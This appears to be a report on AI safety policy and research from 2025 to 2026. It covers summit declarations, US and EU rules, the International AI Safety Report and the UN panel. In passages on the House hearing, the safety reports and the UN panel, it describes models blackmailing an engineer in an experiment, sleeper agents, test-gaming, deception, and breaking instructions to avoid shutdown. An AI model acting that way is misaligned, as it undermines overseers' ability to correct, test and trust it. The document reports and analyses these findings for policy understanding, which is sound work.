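India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and organised its declaration around seven themes, including access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. The section closest to AI safety, the subject of the first summit at Bletchley Park, is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The signatories recognise there the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", and policies that allow innovation while serving the public interest.

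One sentence in that section closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley Park. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The later sentence has "aspects" in place of "risks" and omits the urgency, although AI models had become far more capable in the meantime.

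The same section appears unchanged in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft the Council circulated on 10 February, more than a week before the summit. The wording was therefore not a last-minute concession. That draft was already a revision, though, so someone may have asked for stronger or weaker language earlier in the negotiations.

The declaration attracted many more signatures than any earlier text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations, the embassy's list has 89 names, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91. Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed it along with the United States and China.

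A text that has to satisfy both the United States and Iran is likely to be bland, which may partly explain the change since Bletchley Park. But of the 28 countries and the EU that warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, the embassy lists all except Nigeria and Türkiye as having accepted the new wording.

The American signature is easy to understand, since the declaration contained nothing Vance would have objected to. It described its main initiatives as voluntary, and several as "non-binding", and stressed respect for national sovereignty.

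Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the Paris statement on the grounds that it was too vague about governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi declaration has a section on security, but it has no practical plan for governing AI and does not mention weapons, misuse or human control. Either Britain had lowered its standards or its objections in Paris were not the whole reason for its refusal. Some observers suspected at the time of the refusal that Britain wanted to stay close to the new American administration. The fact that both countries signed in New Delhi fits that suspicion but does not prove it.

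AI companies also made new promises in New Delhi, called the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI so that governments can plan for changes in employment, and to improve the testing of their models in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises are useful, and the second might reveal safety problems that tests in English miss. But in Seoul, less than two years earlier, companies had promised not to build a model at all if they could not make it safe enough.

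## Government policy in Washington, London and Brussels, January 2025 to June 2026

Summit declarations are not binding, so domestic policy is better evidence of whether governments had stopped worrying about dangerous AI. In 2025 the United States cancelled its compulsory reporting rules for frontier models and tried to block state laws, but it kept testing whether models could help people build weapons or break into computers. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute but kept much of its work. The European Union abandoned or delayed several AI rules, but in the same period it told developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models.

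### What ended with Biden's order

President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. The opening of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and most of the perils it lists are familiar ones, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs. The more extreme dangers appear further down, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to become so. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

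- making it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is loss of control, in an American presidential order.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report to the government. The developer of a covered AI model had to disclose what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Until the government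 issued guidance on testing, these had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

The reporting duties initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California's legislators later used in SB 1047. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

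These duties were weaker than those in SB 1047, and far weaker than the licence Altman had requested in May of that year. A company could report alarming test results and release its model anyway. But the government had a right to the information and did not have to rely on companies to volunteer it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal database CounselStack. Three days later he signed order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. The only fault in AI systems that Trump mentioned there was ideological bias.

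Trump's order was a short instruction to undo Biden's, which filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and covered subjects from housing to privacy, so the words it left out matter less than the duties it dropped. Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop or revise anything that conflicted with the new policy, rather than canceling everything at once. This allowed the government's testing of AI models to continue.

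### The AI Action Plan

Trump's January order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The introduction was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compared it to the space race. They promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", and used the word "dangerous" only once, to describe Biden's policies.

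Near the end of the introduction, however, they also promised to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The chapters that follow contain more on such risks than the talk of a race would lead anyone to expect. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of those chapters, includes these proposals:

- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), on systems for controlling AI, and on making models harder to attack. The administration admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood".
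- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. The administration thought these might arise "in the near future", and named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
- Research institutions with federal funding would have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".
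- Agencies would prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services, and a new centre would share warnings about threats to AI security.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk, and it considered the research on interpretability and control central to the document. That reading is reasonable, but most of the proposals were instructions to government agencies, and the firmest rule would apply to laboratories that buy DNA. None of the four proposals would again require AI developers to report to the government, as they had to under Biden.

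The administration wanted to study interpretability because the armed forces cannot safely rely on a model whose behavior nobody can predict. Amit Elazari, the chief executive of a policy intelligence company, had expected something like this. After Vance's speech in Paris, she told CyberScoop that security protections would have a place in the administration's vision as long as they served national competitiveness (*In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation*, 2025). The motive may matter little if the research succeeds, since a method for judging whether the military can trust a model could also reveal whether the model has hidden aims.

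But the plan's section on national security risks in frontier models does not include Biden's third example, a model that evades human control. It mentions "malicious behavior" only in foreign adversaries' AI systems. In July 2025 the federal government was still worried about misuse but had stopped naming misalignment as a danger, though it proposed to fund research that might help prevent misalignment.

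The plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to remove misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. These subjects have little to do with extinction. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, for example, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Kraus thought this aversion might make the administration suspicious of every discussion of AI risk. However, the plan removed diversity and kept pathogens, which suggests the administration could distinguish between the subjects when it chose to.

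### State laws and the "doomers"

Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so American companies faced binding rules mainly from states such as California and New York. The administration and its allies tried to stop the states through preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to that year's main budget bill. Some Democrats supported the idea. Kraus points out that Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, had signed one of the country's main state AI laws in 2024 but now favoured a federal moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

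The Action Plan took a gentler approach three weeks later. Agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and could limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. The administration also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

In December Trump went further with another order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he said he had revoked his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws, so he still needed the courts or Congress to override them.

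He had received little of it by June 2026. In March, the administration sent Congress a legislative framework that called for preemption, but it had not become law, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine. Members of both parties then circulated a draft bill that would create federal rules and temporarily block some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, though that law covers algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic harm.

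Someone can support a single national law and still be concerned about extinction. Companies have good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, and a federal law could be stricter than SB 53. But the ban that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them, so anyone who feared a catastrophe within ten years had good reason to oppose it.

In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence, but that the best models from several companies were performing about equally well.

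This was evidence against a sudden leap by a single developer, but it does not address the other arguments for concern. Several companies could each build a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and close competition gives each of them less time to check whether its systems are safe. A month earlier, Sacks had signed a plan stating that these systems were poorly understood, so his confidence could not have come from knowing how they worked.

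In October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would favour it. In Paris, Vance had raised the same suspicion about large companies.

### The House hearing of June 2025

Some members of Congress took loss of control more seriously in 2025 than the White House did. On 25 June the House committee on competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", where one witness said there were two AI races rather than one.

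Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, agreed that America was competing with China for economic and military advantage. In a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he described a second race, towards superintelligence, that set "humanity against time and our own creation". He warned that the world could face an existential crisis if any nation built superintelligence under current conditions. Some of his examples, which included destroyed power grids, incurable viruses and emptied bank accounts, were catastrophic rather than existential.

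Beall recommended that Washington protect American technology from Chinese theft, promote its use at home and abroad, and prepare for superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty with Beijing if each side could verify what the other was doing. He favoured deregulation and faster military adoption as strongly as anyone in the administration, but he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". The Action Plan, published four weeks later, promised victory in the AI race and did not distinguish the superintelligence race from the wider one.

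Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, was more restrained. He said America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was not enough: "We have to get safety right." He thought what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a stronger federal capacity to test models.

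thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, went through the video and quoted many of the exchanges. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. Clark said that testing could help. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worried that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an international agreement, something like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

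Darin LaHood, a Republican, asked Clark about the proposed ban on state laws, then before the Senate. Clark wanted a federal framework too. He said that without one, Congress would leave a vacuum just as powerful AI arrived.

The most useful disagreement was about whether safety slows a country down. Clark said that it had not so far, and compared AI to cars, which people buy more readily because they have airbags and seat belts. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, answered that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down and that China was having no such debate. Clark's comparison works for faults that bother the customer, such as a chatbot that invents facts, but less well for catastrophes. An airbag protects the car's buyer, whereas a company that buys an AI model gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger from making a virus. Amodei had argued in his 2024 letter on SB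 1047 that markets deal poorly with such risks.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". thezvi himself thought most of it was rehearsed talk about democracy and market share, and he criticised Clark for repeatedly passing up chances to tell members how serious the danger was. Both assessments of the two-hour hearing can be true. It is good evidence that a few members in each party were worried, but it doesn't tell us much about Congress as a whole.

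Some of the worried members turned to legislation. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened the hearing with a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. As thezvi pointed out, nobody yet knows how to ensure either. If the bill barred the release of AGI until someone did, it would in practice ban AGI, and its more anxious supporters may want that.

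In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had both questioned Altman in 2023, introduced a more practical bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to Energy Department tests, including tests for loss of control, and could not release them otherwise. The bill was closer to what Altman had asked the two senators for in 2023 than anything he supported in 2025 was. Congress had passed neither proposal by June 2026.

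The worry spread after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it because it was so good at finding security flaws. Newsday reported that at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time. Other members talked about deepfake pornography, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts.

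### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Kraus treats the new names as part of a general retreat, but concedes that the British change could be seen as cosmetic.

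The institutes' mandates changed along with their names. The British institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but in 2025 it announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The American institute, which had been set up to find faults in American models, gained a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That phrase leaves little room for loss of control, which testers cannot demonstrate in advance as they can a model's ability to find software flaws.

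The British institute continued to work on extreme risks after the change. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers without permission. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Both projects address the danger that most concerns people who warn of extinction. When it dropped bias as a topic, the institute narrowed its work and, if anything, focused more on the severe risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park.

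The American case is more mixed. CAISI kept the most important activity it had inherited, the voluntary testing of unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government set up these tests under Biden, and that the agreements with developers still covered cyber, biological and chemical risks in 2026. CAISI's public work changed emphasis. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Part of it examined whether the models repeated the Chinese government's claims, which the Action Plan had asked CAISI to study.

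Testing also became harder for the public to follow. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for security tests. The agreements covered more companies than before, but the public record shrank. The details later disappeared from the department's website, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

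British legislation lagged behind the work of the government's institute. Kraus notes that the government repeatedly postponed an AI bill in 2025 but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Although Britain had some of the world's best evidence on what frontier models could do, no British law required developers to act on it.

### Brussels

European policy retreated in some ways and advanced in others. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The EU later delayed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

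France had been pushing for lighter rules since well before Trump's election. In 2022 it had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the developers of these models should regulate themselves. Kraus connects the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, had warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill" the company.

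France and its allies did not get what they wanted on the most powerful models. In July 2025, the same month as the American Action Plan, the Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists loss of control as a systemic risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce, along with help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

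Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the AI Act imposes the underlying duties, so a company that does not sign must show that it complies another way. Europe was writing into law promises similar to the unenforceable ones that companies had made about severe risks in Seoul in 2024.

The rules that the EU dropped or delayed mostly concern harm to individuals, such as a bank unfairly rejecting an applicant. A better liability law would have helped after an accident, but neither it nor the high-risk rules were aimed mainly at preventing extinction. The EU ended 2025 with stricter rules on the risks that the laboratory heads had warned of in 2023 than it had at the start of the year, even though its leaders had said little about extinction in public.

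### The American order of June 2026

Mythos changed policy in Washington faster than any of the earlier warnings had. White House officials, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei on 17 April 2026 and discussed the model. They were already working on AI security and now sped up that work. According to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, they considered requiring government approval for new AI systems, and an earlier draft of Trump's cyber defence order gave agencies 90 days to examine a model before its release.

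Trump was due to sign on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" and worried about the competition with China. Sacks, who had left his post by then, had reportedly raised objections with him in person. The version Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary and cut the 90 days to at most 30.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, January 2025 | Trump, June 2026 |
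|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, until officials chose another test | None | Those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set in a classified process |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | No duties | May give the government access for up to 30 days before release |
| Loss of control | In the definition of a dangerous model | Not mentioned | Not part of the test for coverage |
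| Licensing | Not required | Not mentioned | Expressly ruled out as a requirement |

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp break. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) wrote that the order closely mirrored the Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct response to the national security implications of advanced models.

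Trump's June order extended existing policy, since the Action Plan had already proposed government tests for cyber and weapons risks and CAISI was carrying some out. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests, while Trump's invited them to let government experts examine their models. An expert with a month's access to a model could learn much more than one who had only the company's report, but only if the company agrees to take part.

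To reassure the industry, the order also states that nothing in it creates a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House went further on social media and denied that it was conducting AI model oversight at all, according to Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The denial is hard to reconcile with a programme for examining unreleased models, but it shows that the word "oversight" was still unwelcome.

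The administration was responding to a specific danger its officials could see. Banks and government agencies feared that a model like Mythos could break into their networks, and the order directs the Treasury to work with companies on finding and repairing software flaws. The European Commission had the same concern, and on 1 June it confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking ability, so a model that had learned to deceive its developers would not qualify on that ground alone.

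## The International AI Safety Report and the researchers who kept warning

Trump's June 2026 order concentrated on hacking, but scientists advising governments were increasingly worried about models that deceive their developers. They had been collecting evidence for the International AI Safety Report since 2023, and each edition described loss of control more precisely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also kept issuing warnings in their own names, and in 2025 they joined campaigners whose demands went much further than the extinction statement. Sceptics disputed the warnings, but some of their arguments looked weak within a year.

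### Who writes the report

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), appeared shortly before the Paris summit. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month as the New Delhi summit. The British government's AI institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, run the report's secretariat.

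Governments take part by nominating members of an advisory panel, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations each nominated one for the interim report. The American nominee, Saif Khan, worked at the Commerce Department, and the Chinese nominee, Yi Zeng, was a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel helped decide what to cover and commented on the full draft, but the writers made the final decisions on content. The writers expressly avoid recommending specific policies, but a photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) wrongly said they had pushed for tighter regulation.

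Panel members who still disagreed with the interim report could have their objections printed at the end. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and could give policymakers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

Bengio accepted no comments from companies on the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, although he cited their research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions that followed, and OpenAI reviewed the second. The contributors also include prominent sceptics, so the report is not only the view of people who already expected a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who rejects most talk of superintelligence, advised on all three texts, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write the two full editions.

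Bengio and colleagues do not name the United States among the countries nominating panel members in 2026. They present the list as examples, so the omission does not prove that the United States had withdrawn.

The ministers' forewords changed more than the science did. In 2024 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, wrote of "vigilantly safeguarding against downside risks and harms", and her South Korean counterpart mentioned autonomous systems that might exceed human control. In 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to "security, opportunity and growth" and did not use the word "risk". India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, did write about thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which his government left out of the New Delhi declaration the same month.

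### Why the writers give no single probability

The interim report by Bengio and his co-writers divided experts on loss of control into three groups. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it one of the "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The report did not average these views into one figure, because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood or for predicting when AI would have the necessary abilities. According to the report, expert opinion could offer some guidance but could not replace research.

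An average would also have hidden the experts' disagreements over whether anyone would soon build AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) capable enough to escape control, and whether researchers would learn to control them in time. Two experts could both say 10%, one because they doubted that such agents were coming and the other because they trusted the safeguards. New evidence about whether such agents were coming would then change only the first expert's estimate.

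The report was equally careful with theory. Mathematicians have studied idealised agents that pursue a goal as well as they can. Many such agents would resist interference, gather resources and avoid being switched off, because these steps help with almost any goal. But most of this work assumes a random goal, whereas developers have a good deal of influence over what a model learns to pursue. The report concluded that early experiments supported the theory only weakly. It also described AI systems that had learned to give others false beliefs, without any instruction to do so, because this helped them reach a goal.

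The International AI Safety Report did not treat every loss of control over AI as catastrophic. It pointed out that computer viruses have long spread in ways that nobody can fully reverse, yet the internet has survived. It also noted that the 2023 extinction statement does not explicitly mention loss of control.

Bengio later said policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Newsom chose to wait when he demanded more evidence before he would sign a law on catastrophic AI harm.

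### How the passages on loss of control changed

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts involved | 75 | 96 | More than 100 |
| Definition of loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even if they are clearly causing harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
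| Systems of the day | Pose no significant risk of this kind | Lack the necessary abilities, but have made modest progress towards them | Still lack the necessary abilities, but are getting better at working on their own |
| Main new evidence | Early experiments on deception and on gaming objectives | Better programming and scientific reasoning; companies investing in agents | Models that recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

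The International AI Safety Report's wording grew stronger between 2024 and January 2025, while governments were dropping such language from their own declarations. The 2024 version mentioned hypothetical scenarios in which AI causes "catastrophic harm to humans". In January 2025, Bengio and his colleagues added that some experts considered outcomes as severe as human extinction credible. The 2024 version had described experts who thought the risk was low in likelihood but worth considering, and the 2025 version described them as thinking its likelihood was "modest".

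The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early test results for its model o3. In a note added to the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He considered the results relevant to loss of control, although nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how the model would perform in real use. When he presented the report in Paris, he warned that a frantic race between companies could have harmful effects.

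By the autumn of 2025, the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so Bengio's team published two short updates. In October they covered new capabilities and reported that some models could tell when they were being tested and might behave differently as a result. In November they covered safeguards and reported that more companies had published safety frameworks, but that skilled attackers could still get past the models' defences.

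In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues made the point about testing more firmly, writing that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This weakens the reassurance in all three texts that current systems cannot escape control, because developers rely partly on tests to know what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues also reported that agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

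The new definition was more exact but also broader in one respect, since it includes cases where people could regain control at enormous cost. This account has so far not counted those cases as "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such emergencies, bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". An emergency team can still help when regaining control is extremely costly. Even when it is impossible, extinction need not follow, since people might survive without control.

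The second International AI Safety Report also narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered, and left them to a new United Nations panel. This gave critics who see extinction as a distraction grounds to complain, but it also kept loss of control on the agenda in the month that 87 countries endorsed a declaration without the word "safety".

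### A research agenda from Singapore

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers met in Singapore, and in May they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They came from companies and universities in eleven countries, including the United States and China. Their agenda had three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and keeping control of them after release.

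Its premise was that rivals can share some safety research without giving up an advantage. Competing airlines and aircraft makers similarly exchange information about accidents, because a crash hurts the whole industry. The premise works best for methods of monitoring or shutting down a dangerous system. Other safety research also makes AI more capable or useful, so a company has less reason to share it.

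The researchers agreed on what to study, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely a disaster is. The Singapore document is therefore weak evidence of whether scientists had become more worried. But it shows that American and Chinese researchers could still produce a detailed text about controlling AI three months after the Paris summit, where their governments had turned to other subjects.

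### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

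The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members saw enormous potential benefits in AI, but wrote that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways to manage risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". No summit declaration since Bletchley Park's had used the word "catastrophic".

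The panel's passage on control is blunter than anything in the 2024 interim report. The panel wrote that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence was accumulating that agents already did so. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel expected the risk of losing control to grow significantly as people gave AI more freedom to act, because current oversight methods could not reliably catch a model that hid its abilities or intentions.

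The lack of a guarantee does not mean that disaster is likely. Engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fail either, but they can usually estimate how often bridges of that kind do. The panel's more serious point was that AI developers lack comparable methods and largely design the safety tests for their own products.

The panel shares some scientists with the International AI Safety Report, so it does not provide a fully independent second opinion. Bengio is one of its two chairs, and Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf had all helped with editions of the report. Most of the 40 members had no such role, however, and the assembly chose them from every region of the world. They devoted far more space than Bengio's team had to child safety, human rights, languages and unequal access to computing power. They also covered loss of control, which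 undercuts the suggestion by some defenders of the Paris summit that a wide agenda leaves no room for severe risks.

The panel's chairs spoke more freely than the panel did in its writing. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that science could not guarantee AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The other chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know." The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

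### Hinton's and Bengio's own estimates

Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI. In December 2024, shortly after receiving the Nobel Prize in Physics, he told the BBC there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. He had previously said 10%, and many newspapers reported the new figure as an increase. But when the interviewer asked whether his view had changed, Hinton said "not really".

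Earlier in 2024 he had explained that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he lowered it in public to take account of colleagues who were less worried. His 10 to 20% therefore partly reflects their opinions, and it could stay the same even if his own fear rose or fell.

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton expressed some hope at a conference in Las Vegas, suggesting that developers might give AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her child, though nobody knows how to build such an instinct. He argued that a mother is the one familiar case of a more intelligent being that lets a less intelligent one influence it. That December he told CNN that he was probably more worried than he had been two years before, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and at deceiving people.

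In July 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. He later talked less about the odds and more about how much risk anyone should accept. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, which does not show whether his estimate had changed.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that explains and predicts the world without having goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him considerably more optimistic about finding a solution. A month later, he and his colleagues warned in the International AI Safety Report that models were getting better at recognising tests. His optimism is compatible with that warning, because a promising method can't protect anyone until companies use it. Neither man retreated on any of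 the four measures, and each supported a stronger policy in 2025 than the wording he had endorsed in May 2023.

### The book and the open statements of 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, and Yudkowsky has written about the danger for more than two decades. They argue in four steps:

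1. Developers do not write a modern AI line by line. They grow it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training.
2. Training that rewards good behaviour does not ensure that the AI wants what its makers want, just as evolution favoured people who had children but gave them a taste for sugar and a willingness to use contraception.
3. A superintelligence with strange wants would have little use for humans, and would need the energy and materials on which they depend.
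4. It would win any conflict, and its makers would have no second chance to correct their mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They do not predict when it will arrive. Their claim is conditional and applies to AI built with anything like today's methods.

The second step has the most support, since experiments keep producing behaviour that developers did not intend. It is harder to justify concluding from this that extinction is nearly certain. An AI with somewhat mistaken aims might still care about people, or fail in ways that its makers notice while it is weak. Amodei raises a similar objection in his January 2026 essay when he discusses the humanlike personalities of models. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people can't infer a much more capable system's aims from a humanlike manner. Nobody can yet settle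 this by experiment, which is a good reason to doubt near-certainty on either side.

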